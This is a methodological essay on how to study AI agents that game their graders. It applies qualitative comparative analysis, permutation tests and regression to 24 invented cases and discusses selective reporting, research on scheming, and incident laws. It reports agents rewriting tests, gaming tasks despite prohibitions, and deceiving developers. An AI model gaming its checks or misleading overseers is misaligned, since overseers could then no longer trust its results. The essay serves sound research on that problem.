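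Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The first is that an exposed grader makes gaming more likely. Testing it requires comparing the share of agents that gamed with an exposed grader (78 per cent) to the share that gamed without one (zero). A list of anecdotes supplies neither figure. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) makes the same criticism of Theda Skocpol's study of revolutions, which did not provide the data to compare such probabilities. The second claim is that an exposed grader is necessary for gaming. Testing it requires looking for an agent that gamed its task without one, and only reports of gaming can contain such a case.

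### Generalized analytic induction

Ragin's book offers a method designed for positive cases. It builds on analytic induction, which sociologists developed in the 1930s to find conditions that every instance of an outcome shares. Alfred Lindesmith, for example, interviewed more than sixty opiate addicts and concluded that people become addicted only once they recognise their distress as withdrawal and take the drug to relieve it. One addict without that history would have forced him to revise either the explanation or his definition of addiction.

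Generalized analytic induction is less strict and looks for conditions that are widely shared. Ragin sets out 11 steps:

1. Define the outcome as something that happens, such as an agent gaming its task.
2. Find instances of it within a well-defined set. Variety matters more than a representative sample.
3. Study the cases to find the conditions that contributed to the outcome.
4. Score each case on each condition, with crisp or fuzzy scores.
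5. Put the scores in a table with one line for each case.
6. Code the outcome, which is 1 for every case if it is crisp.
7. Convert the table into a truth table. Decide which value of each condition could have contributed to the outcome, and replace the other value with a dash, meaning "irrelevant".
8. Set a minimum number of cases per row and drop the rows that fall short.
9. Simplify what remains.
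10. Rearrange the result to make it clearer, joining related conditions where that makes sense.
11. Go back to the cases and check that the result fits what is known about them.

For the 14 gaming agents, the first six steps only reproduce the existing codes. At step 7, a researcher who expects all three conditions to encourage gaming treats the absence of any of them as irrelevant. Row 111 stays as "G and B and T", row 110 becomes "G and B", row 101 becomes "G and T", and row 100 becomes "G". At step 8, requiring at least two cases per row, as Ragin does in a reanalysis of real data, removes row 100. At step 9, the researcher drops any combination that contains a shorter one, which removes "G and B and T". The result is "G and B, or G and T", which covers 13 of the 14 cases.

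The full set of 24 cases gave the same answer, but the agreement is partly luck. In the full table, the researcher excluded row 100 because three of its four agents were honest. Here the researcher excluded it because it contained only one gaming agent. With a minimum of one case, row 100 would stay, "G" would absorb everything else, and the result would be "G" alone. The same would happen with a minimum of two if the study were twice as large with the same proportions, because row 100 would then contain two gaming agents and the list would still omit the six honest ones.

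At step 10, the researcher can rewrite the result as "G, and either B or T". Ragin suggests joining conditions with "or" when they are alternative ways of meeting a more general requirement. In an invented example of 20 committed Olympic athletes, 13 feel separate from non-athletes and 13 mix mainly with other athletes. All 20 do at least one of these, so Ragin combines the two into a single condition, drawing a boundary between athletes and everyone else. Similarly, a blocked task and training on scores might both make the score a more attractive target than the intended task. This idea is worth testing, but two conditions joined with "or" always cover at least as many cases as either condition alone, so a researcher who tries enough pairs will probably find one where nearly every case meets at least one of the conditions.

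The method can work well with real data. Ragin applies it to only the successful attempts in Stokke's study of shaming in fisheries and reaches the same answer as the intermediate solution from the full data. Both approaches rely on the same expectations about whether each condition helps or hinders, and these expectations replace much of the information that the failed attempts would otherwise provide.

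Researchers can also let their expectations override the evidence. Ragin reanalyses Jocelyn Viterna's interviews with women who joined the guerrillas in El Salvador's civil war. Living with parents or a partner was expected to make a woman less likely to join, but six of the seven women who joined for political reasons lived with one or the other. Ragin left the condition out of that part of the analysis because the data did not fit the expectation. In a study of gaming, the same practice could remove one of the most important findings, such as that most of the gaming agents had instructions not to use the exploit.

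### Shared conditions that explain little

Even a condition that every gaming case shares may be uninformative, because the honest cases may share it too. The invented cases show how much difference the honest ones make:

| Condition | Gaming cases with it | Honest cases with it |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a language model | 14 of 14 | 10 of 10 |
| Exposed grader | 14 of 14 | 4 of 10 |
| Score-trained | 10 of 14 | 5 of 10 |
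| Blocked task | 9 of 14 | 0 of 10 |

A researcher who had only the middle column could not distinguish the first two conditions. Both look perfectly necessary, but every case in this example involves a language model by definition. The middle column also makes score training look slightly more important than a blocked task. The honest cases reverse that order, since half of them were score-trained and none had a blocked task.

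Real studies have the same problem. Ragin observes that the state broke down before every revolution in Skocpol's account, but that states have also broken down in many countries that had no revolution. In Stokke's data, scientific advice accompanied every successful attempt at shaming, but it was also present in three of the four combinations of conditions that failed.

A condition that many negative cases share can still be worth knowing about. Rubinson and Ragin measure the coverage of a necessary condition as the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome. When everyone with HIV eventually developed AIDS, the virus had a coverage of 1.00. Treatment has lowered that figure, but blocking the virus still prevents the disease. A heartbeat is also necessary for AIDS but does not explain it, because every living person has one. Many people do not have HIV, however, and none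 of them develop AIDS.

The exposed grader has a coverage of 14/18, or 0.78, in the full set of cases. On an anecdote list its coverage rises to 14/14, or 1, but every other condition also reaches 1 because the list has no honest cases. The list also leaves out the six honest agents with hidden graders, which are the best evidence that exposure matters.

Ragin would object to treating all the honest agents as one group, because one may have solved its task, another may have failed, and a third may have told the user that the task was impossible. Ragin recommends asking what happened in the cases where the outcome did not occur, then analysing each answer as a separate outcome. A study of gaming should record these differences, since an agent that reports an impossible task is behaving better than one that quietly gives up. But someone deciding whether to hide a set of tests also needs to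 know how often agents that could reach the tests left them alone, and the separate analyses do not provide that figure.

### How reporting can make a condition look necessary

So far we have assumed that the 14 gaming cases were the only ones. For a case to appear on a real list, somebody has to detect it, the people who know about it have to disclose it, and whoever keeps the list has to include it.

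An exposed grader could make a case more likely to pass each of the last three stages. If an agent rewrites its tests, anyone can look for the altered file. Padding a recommendation letter with superlatives is harder to detect, because the only evidence is a bad letter. The altered file also makes the case easy to describe briefly and clearly, so people are likely to publish it and collectors such as Krakovna and METR are likely to pick it.

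Suppose gaming occurs 100 times. In 80 of these episodes the grader is exposed, and 40 of those reach the list. In the other 20 the grader is hidden, and only one of those reaches the list.

| | Episodes | Chance of reaching the list | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed grader | 80 | 1/2 | 40 |
| Hidden grader | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | | 41 |

An exposed grader appears in 40 of the 41 listed cases, a consistency of 0.98. That is well above the 0.9 threshold for necessity, but the true consistency is 0.80. There is also a 36 per cent chance that none of the 20 hidden-grader episodes reaches the list, in which case an exposed grader would look perfectly necessary.

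Smaller differences at successive filters can multiply into a tenfold difference in reporting. An episode with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three filters has about a one in two chance of reaching the list. If the chance at each filter is 37 per cent, the overall chance is about one in twenty. With those reporting rates, even if only half of the 100 episodes had involved an exposed grader, about 91 per cent of the cases on the list would still be expected to involve one.

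A researcher who knew the reporting rates could easily correct for them. The list has 40 exposed cases for every hidden one. If exposed cases are ten times as likely as hidden ones to reach the list, the true ratio is 4 to 1, a consistency of 0.8. Nobody knows the real rates, but a researcher can work out how unequal they would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, the true consistency falls below 0.9 if exposed cases are more than about 4.4 times as likely to reach the list.

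The way people search for cases can also cause the cases they find to share a condition. Anthropic's largest search for break-ins began by selecting transcripts with signs of internet access, which did little harm because a break-in requires a connection. But if a company searched for gaming by looking for altered test files, every case it found would have an exposed grader, which could be seriously misleading.

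Coverage has the same weakness. For a single condition, the coverage of a sufficient cause is the same fraction as the consistency of a necessary one, so in the example it is 0.98 on the list and 0.80 in reality. Coverage can also be wrong for combinations of conditions. If two combinations each accounted for half of all gaming, but people reported one twice as often as the other, their coverage would be 0.67 and 0.33 on the list. If a company then improved its monitoring, these figures could change even if systems still gamed for the same reasons.

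A single well-documented case of gaming with a hidden grader shows that gaming does not strictly require an exposed grader, even if cases are reported selectively. Bird and Layzell's radio circuit is already such a case for specification gaming in general. A list of positive cases can therefore refute a claim of strict necessity, but it cannot establish one, because selective reporting may have left out a counterexample.

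### What a single case can prove

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its designers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Stories like this persuaded many people that apes could build sentences, but the ape researchers had mostly recorded the most impressive signs they saw, without asking how often such combinations would arise by chance.

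The psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. Terrace had begun as an enthusiast, but his results led funders to withdraw from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see the same habits in research on scheming. Much of the best-known evidence consists of anecdotes that researchers came across while testing a model or browsing its written reasoning. Many studies have no control condition and report only that a model sometimes departs from perfect behaviour. Models respond partly at random, so even one with no hidden aims can be expected to lapse occasionally. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they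 take the risk of scheming seriously.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on several of the studies they discuss, accepted much of this. He agreed that claims about how likely a model is to misbehave need control conditions and repeatable measurements. But he defended anecdotes as proof that something can happen. When researchers try to make a model fail, they are often testing a universal claim, such as that the model always follows its developer's specification. One failure is enough to refute that claim, even without a control group.

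Hubinger is right about universal claims, and a comparison of gaming reports can use single cases in the same way. One agent that games its task despite an explicit prohibition shows that prohibitions do not always work. It does not show whether they usually work, which most people who write instructions for agents would want to know. To find out, they would need to know how many other agents obeyed the same instruction.

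Hubinger also separates both uses from tests of ability. If a model does something too sophisticated to have happened by accident, one demonstration may be enough to show that the model can do it. He adds that researchers can easily overrate how sophisticated a behaviour is. For instance, an agent that deletes a failing test may have been trying to cheat or clearing up files.

### Where negative cases could come from

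*The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises researchers to use only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. Suppose a researcher broke this rule by adding 100 pocket calculators to the 24 cases as honest systems with hidden graders. The consistency and coverage of the exposed grader as a necessary condition would stay at 14/14 and 14/18, because neither calculation uses cases that lack both the condition and the outcome. But the share of honest cases with an exposed grader would fall from 4 in 10 to 4 in 110, so exposure would seem to separate gaming from honesty far better than it does.

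The rule can also exclude too much. A researcher who believes that agents cannot game a grader they can't reach might decide that gaming was impossible for the six agents with hidden graders, and remove them. The study could then no longer test whether exposure matters. Researchers have to judge what was possible using something other than the conditions under study. Geddes's selection of countries is a good model because it left out very small countries, rich oil exporters and countries with long civil wars, features that could greatly affect growth but had nothing to do with labour repression.

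Adding a few honest cases to an anecdote list would not be enough. Suppose 100 agents have exposed graders and ten game their tasks. Five of the ten reach the list, along with one of the 90 honest agents, perhaps because someone praised it in a post. The consistency of the exposed grader is then 5/6, or 0.83, which passes the usual cut-off of 0.80 even though the true figure is 0.10. The gaming and honest cases need to come from the same source, or the researcher needs to know what share of each the study captured.

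Complete evaluation logs would meet that requirement. If a company or institute released the record of every run in a test, as Terrace did for every session with Nim, nobody would have chosen which runs to disclose or include. Somebody would still have to detect the gaming, but outsiders could check the runs marked honest. If the full logs are too sensitive to publish, a table of counts would be enough for many purposes. For each model and task, it would need to show how many runs there were, how many involved gaming, whether the system could reach the grader, and how staff checked for gaming.

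When logs are far too large to read in full, a researcher could study every gaming run and match each one with an honest run from the same test. The researcher can't then study the effect of any condition used for matching. For example, two runs from the same model have the same training, so comparing them can't show the effect of score training, and matching runs by task likewise rules out studying the effect of blocked tasks. Taking one honest run for each gaming run also fixes the rate of gaming in the sample at one half, so the researcher needs the total counts to recover the real rates.

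Honest runs are useful even without a close match. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, accepts that studying only positive cases can be valuable when a researcher traces, step by step, how a cause led to an outcome, but recommends checking whether the supposed mechanism also operated in negative cases. Suppose all the gaming agents opened the test file early in the run, and the researcher concludes that seeing the tests tempted them. If the four honest agents with exposed graders also opened the file, seeing the tests cannot be the whole explanation. If those four never found it, the important difference may be whether an agent discovers the exploit.

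Laws that require companies to report incidents could reduce the effect of selective disclosure, but the current ones would not cover most specification gaming. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes the main rules. The EU's AI Act covers serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of infrastructure and serious damage to property, with deadlines of two to 15 days. California's SB 53 also covers some events that have not yet caused harm, including a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. Such deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An agent that steers a boat in circles would not qualify under any of these laws, and neither would most coding agents that rewrite their tests.

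Even when reporting is required, companies cannot disclose incidents they have not noticed. The same survey cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. According to the survey, other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for doing so. Such reports would be useful in a study of gaming because they could include failed attempts. They would still leave out uneventful runs, so an incident form should also require the number of comparable runs the company examined and the number in which the system did as it was asked.

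## Testing whether the result survives error and chance

A miscoded case or chance can mislead even a researcher who has found both gaming and honest cases in the same complete set of logs. The 24 invented cases gave the answer "G and B, or G and T" (an exposed grader with either a blocked task or training on scores). One half of that answer holds up better under checking than the other. The checks here use the conservative solution and a cut-off of 0.80 unless stated otherwise.

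### Changing one code

Four of the five agents in row 101 gamed their tasks, so the row is exactly at the 0.80 cut-off. Suppose a second reader decides that one of the four was clearing up files, not cheating. The row falls to three out of five, or 0.60, and no longer counts as leading to gaming. The result is then only "G and B". "G and T" drops out because row 101 held the only evidence that training matters when the task is solvable.

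A researcher can repeat this for every case, changing one outcome at a time and rerunning the analysis. Seven of the 24 reruns give a different answer. Changing any of the four gaming agents in row 101 removes "G and T" from the answer, and changing any of the three in row 110 removes "G and B". The other 17 changes leave the answer the same. Row 111, for instance, still scores 0.83 after one of its six gaming cases is changed. If two outcomes are wrong, the answer changes for 152 of the 276 possible pairs, or 55 per cent.

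Errors in the conditions matter more. The table depends on 72 codes for conditions, and changing any one of 31 of them changes the answer. Some of these errors put a case into an empty row. For example, if a coder wrongly records one agent in row 111 as having a hidden grader, that agent becomes the only case in row 011. Because it is a gaming case, the row gets a perfect score, and the answer gains a third combination, "B and T".

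Such mistakes are likely. If coders get 5 per cent of outcomes wrong, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one of the 24 is wrong.

Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, ran the same kind of test on real data about 16 countries, seven of which had strong welfare states. The original analysis found that a strong welfare state needs strong unions and a corporatist industrial system, together with either a strong left-wing party or a socially and culturally homogeneous population. Changing one country's outcome altered that result in 4 of 16 reruns. Leaving out one country altered it in 2 of 16, and leaving out two altered it in 24 per cent.

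For two wrong outcomes, Hug puts the figure at just over 60 per cent. That looks too low, since the exact original formula appears in only 21 of the 120 reruns Hug lists. The answer was fragile because only Ireland showed that a homogeneous population could take the place of a strong left-wing party, and only Belgium showed the reverse.

Hug mentions recoding doubtful cases and rerunning the analysis, but does not regard this as a rigorous test. A researcher who has measured how often coders disagree can do better by introducing random errors at that rate, rerunning the analysis a few thousand times and reporting how often each combination still appears in the result. It is also worth rereading the transcripts of the seven cases that can change the answer on their own.

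### Filling in missing codes

Suppose the reports on three of the gaming agents in row 101 omit how the developers trained the model, and the researcher coded these agents as score-trained because most recent models are. Coding them as not score-trained moves them to row 100, where four out of seven agents then gamed their tasks (0.57), and leaves row 101 with one gaming agent out of two. Neither row reaches the cut-off, so "G and T" drops out of the result again.

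There are eight ways to fill three gaps with "trained" or "untrained", and "G and T" holds in only one of them. If even one of the three agents was untrained, row 101 falls to three out of four, or 0.75. Dropping the three cases also removes "G and T", because it leaves the row at one out of two. The finding about training therefore depends on how three gaps in the reports are filled, and the researcher should say so next to the result. "G and B" holds in all eight.

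Each extra gap doubles the number of ways to fill the gaps. Ten gaps give 1,024 ways, and a computer can still check every one. This check is possible only if the coders kept "not reported" as a separate code.

### Moving the cut-offs

The researcher also chose how consistent a row has to be and how many cases it needs. Other reasonable choices give other answers:

| Minimum cases per row | Cut-off 0.75 or 0.80 | Cut-off 0.85 or 0.90 |
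|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | G and B, or G and T | G and B |
| 4 or 5 | G and T | G and B and T |
| 6 | G and B and T | G and B and T |

The bottom of the table matters little in practice, because a minimum of five cases would discard every row in which most agents were honest. The top line does matter, because 0.80 and 0.85 are both acceptable cut-offs and training is part of the answer under only one of them. It is better to publish the whole table than to choose one line and defend it.

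*ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) presents software that repeats the analysis across a range of thresholds and keeps every solution. It is mainly meant for thresholds that turn measurements into codes, such as the score (7 or 8, say) at which customer satisfaction counts as "high". In a study of gaming, an important threshold is the share of runs that must show gaming for a case to count as positive. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the hacking exercise, so that case is positive if one run is enough and negative if half are required.

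Researchers disagree about what to make of an answer that changes with the threshold. As Toyoda explains, Ioana-Elena Oana and Carsten Schneider treat it as a weakness, and their protocol measures how far each threshold can move before the solution changes. In the example, the solution stays the same for any consistency cut-off above 0.25 and up to 0.80, so a researcher who chose 0.80 is at the upper edge of the range.

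Toyoda treats the change as a possible finding. Raising the threshold for the outcome often leaves fewer combinations, each with more conditions. For example, an exposed grader might be enough for occasional gaming, while habitual gaming might also require a blocked task. This interpretation makes sense for thresholds that have a meaning of their own, such as the share of runs, but less so for the consistency cut-off, which is only a rule for reading the table.

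### Could the pattern be luck?

If gaming were unrelated to the conditions, all three agents in row 110 would still be gaming cases about one time in five.

The evidence for "G and B" as a whole is much stronger. Randomly assigning the 14 gaming outcomes among the 24 agents would give one to each of the nine agents with that combination about once in 650 tries. It would give one to at least 10 of the 11 agents with "G and T" about once in 240 tries.

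These figures make the result look stronger than it is, because the researcher did not choose the two combinations in advance. Each of the three conditions can be present, absent or left out, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, or 26 after removing the one that leaves everything out. With six conditions there are 728. Someone who searches 26 combinations has 26 chances to find a pattern by luck. The simplest correction is to multiply each probability by 26, which gives 0.04 for "G and B" and 0.11 for "G and T". Only "G and B" falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. The correction is somewhat too strict, because the combinations overlap and so are not 26 separate chances.

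A permutation test accounts for the overlap. The researcher keeps each agent's conditions fixed, shuffles the outcomes among the agents and reruns the whole analysis, usually thousands of times. The share of shuffles that give a result at least as strong as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce such a result.

The test's result depends on what "at least as well" means. In 83 per cent of all possible shuffles of the example, at least one row reaches the cut-off of 0.80, so QCA would usually find a solution even in shuffled data. Only about one shuffle in 5,000 gives a solution with consistency and coverage both as high as the real solution's, which are 13/14 each. It is therefore very unlikely that all three conditions are irrelevant.

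But one or two conditions could account for the whole result. To test training, the researcher can shuffle outcomes only among the nine agents that had an exposed grader and a solvable task. Four of the five agents trained on scores gamed their tasks, compared with one of the other four. Shuffling produces a difference at least that large one time in six. The same test for blocked tasks, among the 18 agents with exposed graders, produces a difference at least as large as the observed one 4 per cent of the time. Reporting only the "one in 5,000" would make the evidence about training look far stronger than it is.

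*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller 2015) adapted the permutation test to QCA and added a correction for the number of combinations tested. It reanalysed a study of why some Arab Spring protest movements succeeded and found that even very strong QCA results might plausibly be due to chance. The accompanying software, *QCAfalsePositive*, shuffles fuzzy scores and uses a simpler binomial test for crisp ones. Its documentation, *A Simple Permutation Test for Type I Error in fsQCA*, suggests counting one test for each line of the truth table. In the example, that would mean at most eight tests, and so a milder correction than one for 26 tests.

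A permutation test assumes that, if the conditions made no difference, any agent could equally well have had any other agent's outcome. This is doubtful if several cases involve the same model. Three gaming cases from one model on three similar tasks may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so the researcher should shuffle whole groups of related cases rather than individual cases. The test also cannot detect selective reporting or coding errors, because it takes the list of cases and their codes as given.

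### Running QCA on random data

Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, randomise the conditions as well as the outcome. Their test creates 2,000 artificial data sets with the same number of cases as the real one. It draws each condition and the outcome independently, at the same frequencies as in the real data. The test then applies QCA to each data set with the researcher's own cut-offs and records how often QCA returns any result.

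Gibson and Vann use the example of Florida's 67 counties. There were rallies of the conservative Tea Party movement in 19 of them in 2009 or 2010. With five conditions, a consistency cut-off of 0.85 and a minimum of one case per row, QCA found three combinations, all with perfect consistency. It also returned a result for 94 per cent of the random data sets. When Gibson and Vann required three cases per row and a consistency of 0.90, one combination remained and coverage fell from 47 per cent to 32. QCA then returned a result for 6 per cent of the random data sets. They describe the new result as significant at the 0.01 level, which does not match the 6 per cent.

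They also ran QCA on random data sets of 10 to 60 cases to see which choices matter most. Requiring one more case per row roughly halved the odds of a spurious result. A high consistency cut-off helped when the outcome was rare, but not when 90 per cent of cases had it, because most rows then have high consistency. This is a serious problem for collections of gaming reports, in which nearly every case has the outcome. With many conditions, the parsimonious solution was much more likely to be spurious than the conservative one (85 per cent against 25 per cent).

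Drawing each condition independently has the drawback that the random data would include blocked tasks with hidden graders, a combination that never occurs in the invented cases. Gibson and Vann defend the choice by arguing that nobody should treat the observed combinations as fixed. For gaming reports, shuffling only the outcomes seems safer, because conditions often occur together for a reason. For example, a company that sets impossible tasks by mistake may also be careless about file permissions.

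Their test also assesses the cut-offs more than the finding, because it counts any result from random data, however weak. A similar test of the invented cases gives a poor score, with random data producing a result 83 per cent of the time, although random data rarely produce a solution that fits as well as the one from the invented cases.

### More cases bring more errors

Arel-Bundock (2022) argues in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that small data sets leave too many rows empty for QCA to find all the causes, while large ones are harder to keep free of errors. Enlarging a study to reduce the role of luck may therefore introduce more errors.

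Arel-Bundock invented a causal rule linking four conditions to an outcome and generated hundreds of thousands of data sets from it, each with 20 to 300 cases. Some data sets contained one, two or three cases that broke the rule, as a miscoded case would. Arel-Bundock ran QCA on each data set and measured what share of the causal claims in the parsimonious solution were false, and what share of the true claims the solution included.

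Even when every combination was equally common, QCA was unlikely to recover the whole rule with fewer than about 70 cases. When some combinations were more common than others, as is usually the case, QCA typically needed more than 300 cases. Half of the 199 published studies that Arel-Bundock checked had fewer than 63.

With a consistency cut-off of 0.75, one bad case among 20 good ones made about 30 per cent of the claims false, and three made about 60 per cent false. In data sets of about 50 cases, one bad case made 20 per cent false. A cut-off of 1.00, the default in several QCA programs, was worse. One bad case in 300 made 38 per cent of the claims false, because a single exception disqualified a whole row.

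A study of 24 gaming reports would be at the bottom of this range. It would probably miss some causes even if every report were coded correctly, and it would have little protection against a coding error.

### How defenders of QCA reply

Some prominent users of QCA reply that artificial data cannot test a method that depends on knowing the cases. Baumgartner and Thiem (2018) reject that defence in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, because one can test whether a method recovers the true causes only if one knows what they are, and only artificial data guarantee that. But they also argue that all the earlier simulations were defective.

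One of their objections is that a solution can leave out a cause without being false. If the truth is "G and B, or G and T", a study that finds only "G and B" is incomplete but not wrong. This affects how to read the tests above. In the invented cases, all seven outcome changes that altered the answer removed a combination, and none added a false one. Of the four countries that changed Hug's result, two removed a combination and two, Japan and New Zealand, added one. If the original result was correct, only those two changes produced false claims.

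The objection is not an adequate defence of QCA against Arel-Bundock, who counted omissions separately and still found many false claims. Baumgartner and Falk (2024), in *Quantifying the quality of configurational causal models*, object to how Arel-Bundock counted the false claims. Arel-Bundock's measure splits a solution into all the simpler claims it contains, so a single mistake can count several times. In one of their examples, three solutions make the same mistake but score 86, 80 and 77 per cent correct, and the solutions that contain more true information score lower.

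They are right about the measure, so Arel-Bundock's percentages probably exaggerate how wrong a typical solution was. But no solution can be more than 100 per cent wrong, so if the average was 30 per cent, at least 30 per cent of the solutions must have contained some false claim, however one counts.

In Baumgartner and Thiem's simulations, QCA was correct when it produced the parsimonious solution and incorrect when it produced the conservative or intermediate one. They want researchers to immediately stop using those two solutions for causal inference. Someone who reports "G and B" as the main result, for the reasons given earlier about empty rows, therefore can't cite these simulations to defend it.

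Rubinson and Ragin defend QCA on different grounds. They hold that the method only describes the cases at hand, and that causal inference is possible only case by case. If so, most of the worry about chance is misplaced, because shuffling the data can't change the fact that all nine agents with an exposed grader and a blocked task gamed their tasks.

This position is consistent, but it limits what the result can show. If the result only describes 24 agents, it gives no reason to expect other agents to behave the same way, which is what most people who want to prevent gaming are asking about. It also gives no reason to think that hiding the grader would have stopped any of the 24. The reply relies on close reading of the cases to establish causes, which is impossible when a case is one paragraph in a blog post. Coding errors also remain a problem, because if the cases are miscoded, the description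 of them is wrong.

### Coincidence Analysis on the same cases

QCA starts with complete rows and removes conditions. The newer version of Baumgartner's alternative, Coincidence Analysis, instead tries single conditions, then pairs, and so on, and keeps the shortest combinations that reach the threshold (Baumgartner and Ambühl, *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*). The threshold therefore applies to the finished combinations rather than to the rows. The method also sets a threshold for coverage, because a solution that leaves many cases unexplained suggests that there are unmeasured causes, which might be responsible for the whole pattern.

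Raising the consistency threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 does not change Coincidence Analysis's answer for the 24 cases, "B, or G and T", because "G and T" has a consistency of 0.91. QCA drops "G and T" at 0.90 because it tests row 101 separately. At 0.95, Coincidence Analysis drops it too. "B" alone covers only 64 per cent of the gaming cases, too few for Coincidence Analysis to return an answer, whereas QCA would still return "G and B".

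Coincidence Analysis is also less sensitive to wrong outcomes. Only 4 of the 24 possible changes to a single outcome affect its answer, compared with 7 for QCA. Each of the four turns an honest agent with an exposed grader into a gaming case. After any one of these changes, 15 of the 18 agents with exposed graders count as gaming (0.83), and the answer shrinks to "G", a far broader claim about what is sufficient for gaming than the original answer.

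This steadiness has a drawback, because Coincidence Analysis averages over the weak result in row 101 that QCA's row-by-row check exposes. Six of the 11 agents with "G and T" also had blocked tasks, and all six gamed, so they raise the combination's score but are not evidence that training mattered.

Baumgartner and Ambühl report that Coincidence Analysis did better than QCA in their tests with imperfect data. Coincidence Analysis is the better choice for someone who wants to identify causes and accepts the parsimonious view of them, or who suspects a chain of causes. For example, a blocked task might lead an agent to search its files, and the search might lead it to the tests. QCA handles one outcome at a time, so it would not find such a chain. Coincidence Analysis still calls for some caution, because Cooper and Glaesser (2016), in *The set theoretic analysis of probabilistic regularities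 with fsQCA, QCApro and CNA*, ran into problems with causal chains when their data were partly random.

### Logistic regression on the same cases

Logistic regression estimates how each condition changes the odds of an outcome. To allow for causes that work together, the researcher adds interaction terms, which multiply conditions:

log odds of gaming = a + b₁G + b₂B + b₃T + b₄(G × B) + b₅(G × T)

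If b₅ is large, for example, training raises the odds of gaming more when the grader is exposed.

The 24 cases cannot support this model. Every agent with a blocked task also had an exposed grader, so B and G × B are identical in the data and no program can separate b₂ from b₄. This is the same problem as in the dispute between "B" and "G and B", but here it is obvious from the software's output. Also, no agent with a hidden grader gamed its task and every agent with a blocked task did, so some of the estimates are infinite. Some techniques keep them finite, but with so few cases the answer depends heavily on the choice of technique.

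A simpler comparison uses only the nine agents with exposed graders and solvable tasks. The odds of gaming were 4 to 1 for the trained agents and 1 to 3 for the others, an odds ratio of 12. The usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 280, so training might halve the odds of gaming or multiply them by as much as 280, an uncertainty that QCA's "G and T" does not show.

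Clarke (2020), in *Logical Constraints*, argues that quantitative analysis is richer in general, because QCA's two-valued algebra is too weak to express modern social science theories and restricts causes to necessary and sufficient conditions. Baumgartner and Ambühl think the two approaches answer different questions, with regression used to find how much more of one thing goes with more of another, and configurational methods used to find which specific conditions belong together. Regression can also miss a cause that works only in combination, unless the researcher includes the right interaction. With six conditions there are 57 possible interactions, far too many for a few dozen cases.

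The choice between regression and QCA should depend mostly on the data. If a company released the results of a thousand runs for every row of the truth table, regression would be clearly better. It could estimate how much training raises the rate of gaming, show the uncertainty and account for some runs sharing a model. Rubinson and Ragin themselves call QCA the wrong technique for measuring the separate effect of each condition. QCA is more useful when there are a few dozen well-documented cases and the researcher wants to know which combinations of conditions occurred and which transcripts to read next.

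### Checks that published studies leave out

Thomann, Ege and Paustyan (2022), in *Approaches to qualitative comparative analysis and good practices*, complain that the use of QCA too often lags behind methodological advice. Hanckel, Petticrew and colleagues (2021), in *The use of Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA) to address causality*, show how far it lags in one field. They reviewed 26 studies of public health programmes against six criteria:

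| Criterion | Studies that met it |
|---|---|
| Justified the choice of cases | 26 |
| Reported the truth table | 21 |
| Reported consistency and coverage | 21 |
| Explained the calibration adequately | 15 |
| Showed familiarity with the cases | 14 |
| Published the raw table of codes | 10 |

Only five studies met all six. Four others had too few cases for their number of conditions, according to a guideline meant to keep the chance of getting a model from random data below 10 per cent. Some of the missing material may have appeared in other publications.

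Omitting the raw table is the most damaging, because without it nobody can change one code and rerun the analysis. A truth table shows how many cases are in each row but not which codes were doubtful or missing. Researchers who had collected their own data were more often familiar with the cases than those who relied on published studies, as anyone comparing gaming reports would have to do.

Hanckel and colleagues also propose criteria for future studies, including enough cases for the number of conditions and open data where possible. They do not ask for the codes to be varied or for the result to be tested against shuffled outcomes. Researchers studying gaming could meet every criterion and still report "G and T" without mentioning that changing one code would remove that result. They could easily do more, since a table of 24 cases, with a mark beside each doubtful or missing code, fits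 on a single page.

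## Checking the combinations against controlled experiments

The table of 24 invented cases has two empty rows that recoding or reshuffling cannot fill, so the choice between "G and B" and plain "B" rested on an assumption. An experimenter can fill those rows by giving agents a blocked task and a grader the agents cannot reach. Experimenters also count every run, so they get the negative cases that anecdotes leave out. Because they decide which agents can reach the tests, they can rule out explanations based on other conditions that usually accompany an exposed grader.

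### Filling the empty rows

Suppose a researcher takes 100 programming tasks and prepares two versions of each, one solvable and one with a test that contradicts the instructions. An agent attempts each version twice, once where it can read and edit the tests and once where the tests run on a machine it cannot reach. The researcher does this with a model before and after reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells, one for each row of the truth table, with 100 runs in each.

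Only two of the cells are new, but running all eight is worthwhile because a low rate of gaming in the new cells would be weak evidence that hiding the tests helps if the same models hardly gamed these tasks when they could reach the tests. If gaming is common on blocked tasks with exposed tests and close to zero on blocked tasks with hidden tests, the conservative answer, "G and B", was right. If it is about equally common in both, the parsimonious answer was right and hiding the tests does not help.

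A hundred runs per cell give fairly rough figures. The usual 95 per cent interval for a rate p observed in n runs is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

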